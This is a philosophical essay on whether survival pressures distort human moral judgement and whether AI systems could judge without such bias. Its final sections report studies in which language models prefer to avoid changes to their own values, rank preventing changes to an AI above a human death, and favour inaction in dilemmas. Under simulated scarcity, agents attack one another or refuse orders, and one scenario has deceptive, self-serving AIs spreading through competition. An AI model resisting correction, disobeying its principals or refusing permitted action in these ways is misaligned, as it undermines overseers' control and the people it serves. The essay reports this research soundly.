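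*Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms* reviews several studies with similar results. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the media reported widespread antisocial behaviour, but researchers who interviewed and observed people there found that helping was by far the most common response. Another study found that a tsunami had increased trust five years later. Bauer and colleagues combined 16 papers on war, from countries including Sierra Leone, Uganda and Georgia. In experimental games where players could benefit others, people more affected by war violence were more generous or cooperative than those less affected.

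These games took place after the danger, so they do not show how people behave during it. If the extra generosity goes mainly to people on the same side, it could coexist with greater hostility to everyone else. Still, the findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that a threat to survival simply makes people selfish.

The shipwrecks and the earthquakes may differ because a lifeboat place taken by one person is lost to another, whereas neighbours digging through rubble can save more people together than any of them could alone. A drought might be like either. If the farmer's well has water for only one family, her neighbours are competitors, but if they could all dig a deeper well together, she needs them.

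### Scarce grazing in Namibia

Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2014), in *Resource scarcity and antisocial behavior*, studied spite among herders in southern Namibia who graze their animals on shared land. For geological reasons, plants grow better in one part of the region than in the other, so the researchers could compare nearby groups of herders who had long lived with different degrees of scarcity. The herders played the joy-of-destruction game, in which two anonymous players can each reduce the other's earnings without gaining any money. Herders in the area with poorer grazing did so about twice as often.

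In *Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation*, an earlier version of the work, Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2013) also describe a public goods game, in which players choose how much to contribute to a pot that benefits the whole group. They suggest that people cooperate when cooperation brings substantial gains, but become spiteful when there is nothing to gain together and they fear falling behind. This fits the difference between how people behave in lifeboats and in earthquakes.

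On shared pasture, a neighbour's wealth can be a real threat, because he may buy more animals to eat the same grass. Herders who learned to dislike a neighbour's good fortune may therefore have learned something useful. Their spite still looks like distortion, since it led them to destroy the money of a partner who had done them no harm, and they were no better fed for it. The two areas might also differ in ways other than their grass. The study is about the effect of years of scarcity, so it doesn't show that the same herder becomes more spiteful in a bad month.

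### Disgust and condemnation

Disgust helps people stay alive by keeping them away from rotten food and sources of disease. If a bad smell in the room made people condemn a lie more harshly, this survival mechanism would clearly be distorting their moral judgement, since the smell has nothing to do with the lie. Many psychologists have reported effects of this kind, which they attribute to "incidental disgust".

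Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does incidental disgust amplify moral judgment?*, combined 50 published and unpublished studies in which experimenters induced disgust before or during a moral judgement task. On average, disgusted participants judged 0.11 standard deviations more harshly than the control group (*d* = 0.11). If judgements follow a bell curve, about 54 per cent of disgusted participants would be harsher than the average control participant, compared with 50 per cent if disgust had no effect. Smells and tastes had the strongest effect.

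Researchers are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect, and when Landy and Goodwin corrected for this, the estimated effect of disgust on moral judgement disappeared (*d* = −0.01). They also regard their uncorrected estimate (*d* = 0.11) as an upper limit, because many of the experiments might have changed something besides disgust.

People who are easily disgusted tend to be harsher moral judges. *Specificity Versus Generality* (Donner, Azaad and colleagues, 2023) combined 512 results from 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23, which means that differences in disgust sensitivity account for about 5 per cent of the variation in moral judgements. This is better evidence of a link, but it doesn't show that disgust causes the harsher judgements. According to *Re-evaluating moral disgust* (2017), people who are sensitive to many other feelings also make more extreme judgements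 about many things, not only morality, so perhaps some people react strongly to everything. *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (2025) still describes the debate as unresolved, and one open question is whether "moral disgust" is real disgust or only a figure of speech.

### Reminders of death

According to terror management theory, people who are reminded that they will die cling more tightly to their culture's values. The theory's supporters think this helps explain conflict between groups and even war. In the usual experiment, some participants write about their own death and others write about something else, and the researchers compare how strongly the two groups defend their country or its values.

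*Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2022) repeated a well-known 1994 experiment of this type at 17 laboratories, with 1,550 participants after exclusions. It was meant to test whether a replication works better when the original researchers help to design it, but it could not do so because the effect did not appear under any conditions. *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* (2020) reanalysed the data in many different ways, and most of the analyses gave evidence against the effect.

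*Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two more experiments, one with 101 people in a Norwegian laboratory and one with 784 Americans online. Both tested whether reminders of death affect patriotism and willingness to help others, and the effects failed to replicate. Some defenders of the theory propose that thinking about death strengthens whichever social norm a person has in mind, so it could make people kinder as well as harsher. Schindler, Hildard and colleagues (2022) reviewed the evidence for this in *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* and called for large experiments with plans registered in advance before anyone places much confidence in it.

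The largest recent project, reported by Rife and colleagues (2025) in *Registered Replication Report*, studied 3,447 people at 22 laboratories in 11 countries. It measured how readily thoughts of death came to participants' minds, not what they valued or condemned, so it tests a different claim.

### The hungry judge

Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, analysed 1,112 rulings by eight experienced Israeli judges on two parole boards. Each judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and stopped for a late-morning snack and for lunch. Prisoners won about 65 per cent of the time at the start of the day and just after each break, but their success rate fell almost to zero by the end of each session.

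Danziger and colleagues suggest that repeated decisions tired the judges, who then made the easier choice of leaving the prisoner where he was. Favourable rulings took longer, 7.4 minutes against 5.2, and needed longer written verdicts. The researchers point out that they could not test the effect of food directly, since a break also brings rest and perhaps a better mood. The pattern in the rulings may therefore reflect tiredness rather than hunger.

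Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that the order of cases was not random. They interviewed lawyers, a parole judge and prison staff, and learned that a board tries to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually go last. Those prisoners won 15 per cent of their cases, against 35 per cent for prisoners with a lawyer. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline in favourable rulings remained when they took legal representation into account, though they did not report whether it was as steep.

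Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, calculates that a fall from 65 to 5 per cent corresponds to *d* = 1.96, a very large effect for psychology. A 23-laboratory test of whether mental effort depletes self-control found *d* = 0.04. Glöckner then simulated a judge who makes no errors, hears cases in random order, and postpones any case that looks too long to finish before the break. Suppose 100 cases are waiting and 36 deserve to succeed, which is the rate across all the rulings. With five minutes left, the judge could finish 12 per cent of the cases that deserve to succeed and 46 per cent of the others, or about 4 and 29. About one in eight of the finished cases would therefore succeed, even though hunger and tiredness influenced none of the rulings.

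This explanation requires judges to have some idea of how long the next case will take, and Danziger and colleagues say that judges had no such information. Glöckner answers that a rough impression would be enough. He also shows that a decline can appear without any foresight, partly because the researchers dropped the last 5 per cent of the data from each session. His simulations show that the effect is exaggerated, but they don't prove that it is zero. In Nautilus' *Impossibly Hungry Judges*, the psychologist Daniël Lakens argues that psychologists should stop teaching or citing a result this implausible. *Are Sleepy Punishers Really Harsh Punishers?* tested a related claim, that judges pass harsher sentences when they are short of sleep, and found no evidence of it in sentences from 2004 to 2016.

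Advocates of artificial intelligence in law often cite the hungry judges as proof of human bias. Chatziathanasiou (2022) argues in *Beware the Lure of Narratives* that the finding is too doubtful for this purpose. Even if the finding held, it would be a limited argument, because a late lunch comes nowhere near threatening a judge's survival, and feeding judges would be simpler than replacing them.

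### Does danger distort values or reveal them?

There is stronger evidence that survival pressures change how people act than that they change moral judgement. Women died more often than men in most of the shipwrecks, and people who have lived through war seem to behave more generously in games, whereas experiments with disgust and thoughts of death have found little or no change in what people condemn or value. But researchers cannot starve or endanger their participants, and a bad smell or an essay about dying is a weak substitute, so real terror might affect moral judgement in ways that no ethical experiment could detect.

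Even a large and reliable effect would need interpreting. Torgler told CBS News that he and his colleagues chose extreme situations because people in them "will reveal their true preferences." On this view, a man who takes a child's place in the lifeboat shows what he always cared about most, which his good manners on dry land had concealed. Others might say that panic hides what he cares about, and the survival figures fit both views. A constructivist would ask what the man thinks once he has had time to reflect. The danger led him away from his own values if he is ashamed of what he did and would give up the seat given a second chance, but not if he can defend his choice in light of everything else he believes.

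These studies don't show whether our values were distorted at their origin. Suppose that hungry judges really do refuse parole more often. The same case then gets different rulings before and after lunch, and at least one is wrong if the law allows only one. But a judge who has eaten still has a sense of fairness that natural selection helped to shape, so his rulings cannot serve as an undistorted standard. Conversely, if no threat ever changed anyone's judgement, Street's argument would be unaffected, because it concerns values that people hold when they are calm and well fed. Everyone in these studies, including the comparison groups, needed food and water to survive, so the studies only compare people under more pressure with people under less.

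## A judge with no survival at stake

Everyone in those experiments had a body to keep alive, so the results can't show how someone with no survival at stake would judge. Philosophers have to imagine such a judge. The last step of the argument about distortion assumes that this judge would divide the farmer's water with less bias than the farmer would. An older description of the perfect moral judge and a remark by Nietzsche about the living seem to support this step.

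### The ideal observer

The philosopher Roderick Firth argued in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1951) that to call an act right means, roughly, that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. According to a summary from EPFL, a Swiss university, this observer knows every non-moral fact and can consider them all at once, including how things feel to everyone involved. It is disinterested and dispassionate, so it has no favourites or personal hatreds. It is also consistent and otherwise normal.

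In the drought, the observer would know exactly how much water was left and could imagine each child's thirst as vividly as its own. Firth did not let it know moral facts, because that would make his definition circular. A right act would then be one approved by somebody who already knows which acts are right. Supporters of the non-precarious judge face the same restriction. They have to show that having no survival at stake would lead the judge to the right answers, and can't define it as the judge who reaches them.

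Firth's observer is disinterested, so it has no child of its own to favour, but it is otherwise normal, so it keeps the general sympathies of a human being. Without these it might not react to a thirsty child at all. Natural selection helped to produce those sympathies. Among Street's insect-like people, an otherwise normal observer would presumably be content to see a useless worker starve. So Firth's conditions remove partiality between individuals but leave in place most of the outlook that Street's argument calls into question.

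Ben-Moshe argues in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* that Firth's ideal observer is too idealised. Firth said that any plausible description of the observer would be "a partial description of God", and it is hard to see how we could find out such a being's reactions or why they should bind us. Ben-Moshe prefers the impartial spectator of Adam Smith, the eighteenth-century economist and moral philosopher. In Smith's account, people learn to see themselves through the eyes of others. They then notice that real bystanders are often misinformed or have a personal stake, so they imagine one who is well informed and has no stake in the quarrel. This imagined spectator is still a human being who eats and drinks.

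### A party to the dispute

Nietzsche, in *Twilight of the Idols* (1889), seems to ask for someone further removed. He wrote that the living cannot estimate the value of life because they are "an interested party, even a bone of contention, and not judges". The dead can't do it either, he added, "for a different reason", which he did not state. Later in the book he wrote that a person would have to stand outside life and also know it as well as everyone who has ever lived it. He concluded that the problem is out of our reach.

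Nietzsche therefore required a judge to have both distance and experience, but the argument about distortion includes only the first requirement. He dismissed the question because no such judge could be found, and did not recommend an outsider as a better judge.

His question was also much larger than the farmer's. Every living person is a party to a dispute about whether life is worth anything, but somebody from a valley with plenty of rain can judge a dispute about a well. Similarly, a judge who owns shares in one of the companies in a case steps aside, and nobody objects that the replacement also needs an income.

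Even in the dispute over whether life is good, having a stake doesn't determine which side a person takes. The sages Nietzsche attacked, including Socrates, had a stake in life because they were alive, yet they judged that it was no good. Nietzsche put their verdict down to physical decline. Someone who knew only that they had a stake in life could not have predicted which way they would lean, and so could not have corrected for their bias.

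### Removing a cause and supplying one

If survival pressures pushed human values away from the truth, a judge who never felt those pressures would be free of one source of error. The judge's values could still be wrong, because being free of that error doesn't mean that anything has led the judge to the truth.

Ben-Moshe discusses a spectator in a slaveholding society who knows all the facts about a quarrel between two slaveholders, has nothing to gain from it, and applies the local rules fairly, but never counts the slaves as people whose interests matter. Ben-Moshe thinks a more universal spectator, who considers everyone the act affects, would correct this. That seems right, but the local spectator already had nothing to gain, so the correction comes from an additional value, that nobody's interests are privileged.

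The non-precarious judge must also have got its values from somewhere, and Street's dilemma arises for any cause that heavily influenced values if the best scientific explanation of that influence isn't that it tracked the truth. Whatever shaped the judge would probably meet both conditions more easily than natural selection does. The farmer's values also depend on her upbringing and her own reflection, but if a single teacher gave the judge all its values, the teacher's wishes explain them without any mention of their truth. If that teacher was human, the judge has acquired evolved human values indirectly. If the values came about by chance, nobody has a reason to expect them to be true. And if the teacher selected only true values, the realist has to explain how the teacher knew which ones were true.

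A judge with a different history might still be useful. If creatures as different as the farmer and the judge arrive at the same rule, their agreement looks like evidence for it. The strength of that evidence depends on how reliably each of them picks the right rule. Suppose there are ten possible rules for sharing the water, all equally likely at the outset to be right. If neither the farmer's values nor the judge's have any connection with the truth, each is in effect picking at random, and a rule they agree on has only a 10 per cent chance of being right. If each independently has a 30 per cent chance of picking the right rule, and is otherwise equally likely to pick any of the wrong ones, a rule they agree on has about a 62 per cent chance. Their agreement therefore adds support only if their values already have some connection with the truth.

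### A judge that starts with nothing

Reflection, as Street describes it, tests some evaluative judgements against others. A judge that began with no values would be free of influence, but it would have only the facts and its own reason to consult, and so no evaluative judgements to test.

Suppose a judge with no survival at stake knows every fact about the drought, including that the well yields 40 litres a day, that four families need it, and which children will die under each way of dividing the water. It can reject a plan that hands out 50 litres a day because the well doesn't yield that much, but it has no reason to prefer a plan on which all the children live to one on which two of them die. This judge is indifferent to the children, while an impartial judge would care about them all equally.

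Perhaps the facts about feeling would fill the gap, since Firth's observer can imagine exactly what thirst is like. If the judge imagines the child's thirst, including the desperate wish for it to end, it has an evaluative attitude after all, copied from a creature that needs water. If it imagines the sensation without the wish, it is like the patients who still felt their pain but no longer minded it, and it has missed what makes thirst miserable. Realists who think we know directly that pain is bad could welcome the first possibility, because the judge would have learned a truth about value without having evolved to believe it. This might well work on their view, though the judge would have needed living creatures to discover that truth.

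A Kantian would object that reason contains at least the principle that we must respect other rational beings. De Lazari-Radek and Singer likewise think reason supplies impartial concern. If either view is correct, a purely rational judge would have something to start from, and this may be the most promising defense of the unbiased judge. The judge would still need to find out what is good for the beings it respects, and most of what is good for the farmer comes from her needs.

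### Bias against ignorance

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that there is a true degree of harm that a child suffers by going without water for a day, and that we can place it on a scale from 0 to 100. Several judges estimate it in many cases. A common way to score them is the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared distances between a judge's estimates and the truth. It has two parts:

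mean squared error = bias² + variance

The bias is how far the estimates are from the truth on average. The variance measures how widely they scatter around their own average, and it is the square of the standard deviation. With invented numbers, three judges might compare like this:

| Judge | Bias | Standard deviation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living judge, partial to her own child | 3 | 1 | 9 + 1 = 10 |
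| Unbiased but poorly informed judge | 0 | 4 | 0 + 16 = 16 |
| Living judge who knows her bias and subtracts it | 0 | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

The unbiased judge does worst, because it makes larger mistakes in both directions. It would beat the uncorrected living judge only if its standard deviation were below about 3.2, the square root of 10. The living judge who corrects herself does much better than either.

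But she can correct herself only if she knows the size and direction of her bias. A conscientious mother might wrongly suspect that she is too hard on her own child, and add 3 to her estimates instead of subtracting it. Her bias would then be 6 and her error 37. She can find out which way she errs only from cases where somebody knows the right answer. A doctor can supply such cases for dehydration by measuring it, but nobody can measure how much one child's thirst matters compared with another's, so she can't check her correction to that judgement. This limits what the example can show about moral truth, because it works best when the question is least about morality.

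Unbiased judges do better in the example if they work together. When judges make independent errors, averaging their estimates divides the variance by the number of judges but doesn't reduce a bias they all share. Averaging the estimates of two unbiased judges with a standard deviation of 4 gives a mean squared error of 8. A panel of living judges who all have a bias of 3 can never get below 9, however many there are. If selection gave all human beings the same bias, consulting more of them won't remove it, and even badly informed outsiders could be worth hearing.

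But the outsiders' errors may not be independent. Judges who have never been thirsty might all underestimate thirst. Some evidence for this comes from people born unable to feel pain. In 2006 the neurologist Nicolas Danziger (not the Danziger of the parole study) and his colleagues showed them video clips of injuries in which nobody's reaction could be seen or heard. These participants rated the pain lower than other people did, and their ratings varied more, so on this task their inexperience seems to have produced both a shared bias and more individual error. When they saw faces expressing pain, they recognised it about as readily as anyone else.

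### Having no stake, never having had one, and knowing about other people's

People born unable to feel pain still have to stay alive, so they still have a stake in survival. Feeling pain and having a stake in survival are easy to confuse because most people have both. The proposal to find a judge with no survival at stake could mean several different things.

A woman who once farmed in the valley and now lives in a city with plenty of water has nothing to gain from the well, but she remembers what thirst is like. She comes close to meeting both of Nietzsche's requirements, on the scale of a village. People usually look for this kind of judge, who needs to survive like anyone else but has no stake in the outcome.

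Removing the stake in survival may also not remove the partiality. Suppose the farmer learns that she will die within a week whatever she drinks. She will probably still want the well for her children as much as before, if not more. Selection favours leaving descendants, and her own survival was only part of that, so even an immortal judge could favour its family.

A judge that had never had needs would be free of such attachments unless it had acquired them in some other way, but it would have no memories of need to draw on. Jonas would expect it to fail earlier, in recognising which things have a good at all. Some enactivists hope that biology can prove that organisms have purposes. Hverven and Netland reply that anyone who looks for this proof must already have an idea of what would count as evidence of purpose, and seems to get that idea from being alive. On this view, the judge would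 be like Jonas's mathematician god. It might have complete measurements of the valley without knowing that the farmer had a good and the pump did not.

This shows at most that the judge couldn't work it out alone. The judge could learn from the farmer and her neighbours what thirst does to them and how much they mind it, as a doctor learns about illnesses he has never had. The experiment with people born without pain suggests that this would work fairly well when the sufferers could make themselves understood, and less well when they couldn't, as with infants or animals.

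### Less biased, or blind?

Whether the judge would see more truly than the farmer depends on what there is to see.

For a moral realist, whether a judge with no survival at stake would have better values than the farmer depends on how humans came by whatever moral knowledge they have. If selection had nothing to do with moral truth, the farmer's values are suspect, and the judge's are better only if their source was connected to the truth in a way that selection wasn't. If selection favoured values because they were true, the need to survive made our values more accurate, and a judge that never had this need lacks that source of accuracy. The judge also lacks it on third-factor replies, which hold that our values are roughly right because they grew out of a concern for survival and survival is good. So realists who are confident in human values have the least reason to want a judge without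 a human history, unless it learned its values from us. Realists who distrust human values have more reason to want one, but their distrust leaves them badly placed to tell a good judge from a bad one.

Constructivists don't think there is a common truth for the judge to be closer to. What is valuable for the farmer or the judge depends on their own attitudes. The judge could still be a good adviser. Because it doesn't get thirsty, thirst can't stop it from noticing that the farmer's laundry uses water that, by her own standards, should go to her neighbours' children. It would be less biased in the sense that it could see more clearly than she does what her own values imply. If it based its advice on its own values instead, she would have no reason to take it.

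The ideal observer can fit either realism or antirealism. Ben-Moshe distinguishes the view that an ideal observer's responses are evidence of what is right from the view that they make it right. On the second view, a theorist could make having no survival at stake one of the ideal conditions, and then the judge could not be wrong. But another theorist could require observers to have known hunger and thirst, and would get different verdicts about the well. Ben-Moshe tries to answer the charges that any such choice is ad hoc and that it needs a further standard to justify it. His answer builds the ideal from ordinary people's dealings with one another, so it doesn't support a judge who has never been one of them.

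The organic account was supposed to support the opposite conclusion, that the judge would be blind. That conclusion is wrong if the account means that an organism's good is whatever keeps it alive. The farmer's need for water is then a fact about her body, and a judge with no body could know it, just as a vet can know that chocolate is bad for dogs. But the judge would be no less biased than the farmer about how to share the water, because the account gives nobody a way to weigh one organism's good against another's.

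If the organic account means that value depends on each organism affirming its own existence, a judge that affirms nothing has no values. It could know that water matters to the farmer, but nothing would matter to the judge itself. Not caring in this way is the strongest form of blindness the account supports. If the account describes only how value began, the judge need not be blind.

The judge's indifference might matter less than it seems. A clerk can apply a water-rationing scheme correctly without caring who gets water, and a judge with no survival at stake could do the same, perhaps more reliably because it would never be thirsty or tired. But somebody has to write the scheme, and if the farmer and her neighbours write it, the judge will apply their values more evenly than they could, including any distortions in those values.

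## Whether AI systems are judges without survival at stake

An AI system is the obvious candidate for a judge with no bodily needs and no children. In *Homo Sapiens 2.0* (2001), the philosopher Eric Dietrich argued that evolution left human beings with vices such as racism and sexism, and that we should build machines with only the better side of our nature and then let them replace us.

*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018), by Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu, makes a much more modest proposal for software modelled on Firth's ideal observer but starting from its user's own values. Such software could point out the farmer's inconsistency about the laundry water. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers objected in 2020 that this kind of adviser leaves its user too passive, and proposed one that asks people about their reasons, as Socrates did.

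These proposals assume that a machine can be free of human partiality. People now consult large language models about moral questions, and companies build these models in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of human writing. In fine-tuning, developers adjust it, often by rewarding the answers that people rate highly. Evolved partialities could enter through the writing or the ratings, and the ratings also put their own pressure on the model.

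### What models pick up from human writing

Language models reproduce the most frequent patterns of word use in their training text, as Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) explain in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*. Moral attitudes are among those patterns. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models form moral categories without anyone teaching them ethics. It adds that training on mostly English text can tilt them towards the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

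Some AI systems' moral judgements look like evolved human intuitions acquired second hand. Greene and Singer attribute people's reluctance to push a man off a footbridge to save five others to natural selection. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o never said yes to the push in 1,000 trials, though it said yes to pulling the lever in the ordinary trolley case 41.5 per cent of the time. OpenAI's o1-mini, which works through a problem before answering, said yes to the push 40.1 per cent of the time and to the lever 99.2 per cent. Reasoning may have overcome an inherited intuition, but OpenAI may also have trained the two models differently in other ways. Both models are also old by now.

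Some human biases in models did not evolve. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Road Rage Against the Machine* that people and language models share a tendency to blame driverless cars, which our ancestors never encountered.

On some measures the models are less partial than people. *Large language models exhibit speciesist bias against animals* reports that models scored between 1.8 and 3.3 out of 7 on a questionnaire about favouring humans over other species, while an earlier sample of 1,122 Americans averaged about 3.6. Xu, Zhu and Yan tested nine models on dilemmas involving protected attributes in 50,400 trials and found significant biases in all of them, but the openly available models leaned towards marginalised groups, the reverse of ordinary out-group bias.

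*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) places people and models in a space of basic values such as power, tradition and universalism, where the average distance between two people is 0.527. The closed commercial models lie about 87 per cent further than that from the average person, and the open ones about 43 per cent further. They sit at the end that people publicly endorse, which the paper attributes to training signals that amplify the most positively framed human preferences. So these models seem to reflect the values people praise more than the ones they live by. That might be an improvement, since people probably praise fairness more steadily than they practise it. It also means that people's approval determines the models' answers.

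### A bias towards doing nothing

The best-known evidence of bias in models' moral advice comes from *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025). *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the paper's four experiments. In the first, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 answered the same questions as 285 Americans. Nine questions set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought, and the models gave more altruistic answers to these than the people did. Dietrich would have hoped for this result, although a model gives up nothing by saving water.

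In 13 moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. They also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Both biases persisted when the researchers rewrote the dilemmas and used everyday quarrels taken from Reddit.

The last experiment compared versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had both biases, while the version that was only pretrained and one fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments had neither. If the bias towards inaction came from human writing, the pretrained version should have shown it. Maier concluded that it came from the company's efforts to make the model behave as a good chatbot. The experiment covered only one family of models, but it counts against the simple view that AI systems pick up evolved biases from human writing.

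In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested eight models for the bias with 218 pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer and left it suffering on the road, and a friend can kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend will kill it only if the driver says to. In the second, the friend will kill it unless the driver objects. A model that advises the driver to do nothing in both versions leaves the deer to suffer in the first and lets it die in the second, so its advice can't depend on what is better for the deer.

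The share of pairs in which a model advised doing nothing in both versions ranged from 55 per cent for Google's small Gemma 3 to 6.3 per cent for its Gemini 2.0 Flash. In each of three families the larger model did this less often, and in the Llama family the share fell from 49.1 to 11 per cent. But Gemini advised intervening in both versions of another 22.7 per cent of pairs, so its advice was inconsistent in 29 per cent. The larger Llama was inconsistent in only about 16 per cent.

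These figures probably overstate the problem in ordinary use, because Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which simulated followers of five moral theories disagreed. Across the eight models, the average rate of doubled inaction was about 30 per cent in the dilemmas they kept and 12 per cent in those they left out. Asking a model to state a moral principle before it answered reduced the bias towards inaction, but also made it intervene both times more often.

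### How models weigh lives, and themselves

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, and then found the scale of utilities that best fitted each model's choices. To compare lives in different countries, the researchers fitted a curve for each:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Here N is the number of lives, and a and b are constants for each country. If a is 1 for both the United States and Japan, and b is 2.3 higher for Japan, then one Japanese life has the same utility as N American lives when ln N = 2.3, or N is about 10. The researchers found that GPT-4o valued lives at roughly this rate, ten American lives to one Japanese life. In its choices, GPT-4o also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

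The figure of ten is less solid than it sounds. On a logarithmic curve, going from one life to ten adds as much utility as going from ten to a hundred, so a fairly small difference in utility can produce a large ratio of lives. The direction is also odd, because writing by biased people, much of it in English, would presumably favour English speakers, yet GPT-4o's choices ranked American lives below Chinese ones and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones.

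Other results in the paper look more like a stake in survival. Larger models' choices were less favourable to futures in which their values had changed. For outcomes in which an AI copies itself, the researchers also calculated a score by multiplying the copy's relatedness to the original by the reproductive benefit. This is the rB term of Hamilton's rule, without the cost term. The models' choices agreed moderately with that score, and for some models the measure of agreement exceeded 50 per cent.

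Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether such preferences hold when a model is doing a task. They repeated the method with 50 outcomes and five models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and posed the choices either plainly or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of outcomes hardly changed, but the exchange rate between a typical pair of outcomes was 2.47 times as high in one setting as in another. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices in the school essay ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death there. The same was true for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three settings.

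Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the settings change a model's preferences or only its guess about what the user expects. Either way, the newer result makes it hard to credit the models with a steady interest in their own continuation, just as a farmer who cared about staying alive only when writing essays would not care about it much. People who want to live wrote the text that models learn from, so a model that continues a first-person passage about being switched off will probably often object, even if it has nothing at stake. Smaller changes can also affect models' answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to alter models' moral answers.

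### Selection by customers

Even a machine that learned nothing from people could be subject to selection. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection: they vary, developers copy the successful ones, and some designs spread faster than others. He imagined companies giving their systems rules of different strictness. A system told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it, and so should usually earn more. Competing companies would adopt the laxer system, and the most influential AIs would end up deceptive and self-serving. Hendrycks presented this scenario as speculative, and it was a forecast from general principles rather than a finding about existing products.

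Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, reach a similar result in a mathematical model, but for nearly the opposite reason. Pairs of strangers play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. Some players are selfish. Others are conditional cooperators, who enjoy mutual cooperation but will cheat if they expect to be cheated. Each player acts through an AI that is either unconstrained or "moral", meaning it can only cooperate. Players can see which kind of AI their partner has, but not whether their partner is selfish.

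Suppose that mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual cheating pays 1 each, and a cheat who meets a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator 0. Conditional cooperators, who make up 30 per cent of the population, value mutual cooperation at 3 more than it pays. By Ao and Wu's formula, they need at least an even chance that the other person will cooperate, so without a moral AI everybody cheats and earns 1. If one conditional cooperator adopts the moral AI, three times in ten she meets another, who cooperates because he sees that she can't cheat. That is worth 6 to her, and she gets nothing the rest of the time, so she averages 1.8 and is glad to have the moral AI. But in money she averages only 0.9, less than the 1 she would earn without it, while each selfish person who meets her takes 5.

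Ao and Wu assume that whichever kind of person earns more becomes more common. Conditional cooperators therefore become rarer, and demand for the moral AI falls until nobody uses it. In Hendrycks's scenario a strict rule is a handicap, whereas here people want the AI because it can't cheat. The result depends on people having to deal with whomever they meet. If they can refuse, there is an equilibrium in which everyone uses the moral AI and avoids those who don't, and selfish people gain nothing, although other equilibria still favour them. No data support the model's account of how preferences spread, so it shows only that a well-behaved AI could lose its market without any moral defect.

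Fine-tuning selects on a smaller scale, and both of Street's explanations of human values have counterparts in it. Raters might reward an answer because it is true, or because it is pleasant, cautious or unlikely to cause a complaint. The bias towards inaction in the chatbot version of Llama fits the second explanation better. Unlike natural selection, developers can decide to reward sound moral judgement. They would still have to know which judgements are sound, as the imagined judge's teacher would.

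### Agents that can die in a game

A few experiments give AI agents something like a stake in survival. In *The Odyssey of the Fittest*, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2025) had three agents try to stay alive in a text adventure and scored the ethics of their actions. One agent ran on GPT-4o, and the other two were much simpler statistical learners. As the danger grew, the agents' ethical conduct became unpredictable. The GPT-4o agent survived better than the other two and behaved more consistently, so in this small comparison better survival did not come with worse ethical conduct.

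Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents in a simulated landscape where they spend energy, die when it runs out, and can gather food, share it, reproduce or attack one another. Without being told to survive, the agents shared and reproduced when food was plentiful. Under extreme scarcity, the attack rate in the strongest models passed 80 per cent. In another test, the agents were told to fetch treasure from across a deadly zone, and the share that obeyed fell from 100 to 33 per cent.

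This looks like the Namibian herders' spite, or how people might behave in a lifeboat. But human writing often has starving characters who fight and soldiers who refuse suicidal orders, and a model continuing such a story would plausibly make its character do the same. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, which their makers have since replaced, and newer models might differ on both kinds of result.

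The agents' behaviour favours their own continuation, but they aren't precarious in the way organisms are. When an agent's energy reaches zero, the program stops prompting the model for that character's moves, and the model's files are unchanged. A bacterium has to rebuild itself constantly from what it takes in, whereas a language model can sit unused on a disk for a year and then answer questions as before. People supply its electricity and repair its hardware, and its answers play no part in making its components.

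One could object that a model does depend on what it does, since a company will retire one that performs badly. It does, but this kind of retirement is closer to selection than to metabolism. A farmer also stops sowing a variety of wheat that yields too little, and the yield matters to her, but it isn't what keeps any single plant alive. Fitness is separate from having a life to maintain, since a sterile mule has a life to maintain but no fitness. A popular language model has something like fitness, counted in copies and customers, but no life to maintain.

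So present AI systems could serve as judges with no survival of their own at stake, but they are still subject to the pressure that worried Street, because it acts on which values get copied and doesn't depend on a fear of death. Engineers might one day build a machine that has to find its own energy and renew its own parts. Defenders of the organic account would then have some reason to think that things were good or bad for the machine, and the farmer would have a reason to ask whether it wanted the water for itself.
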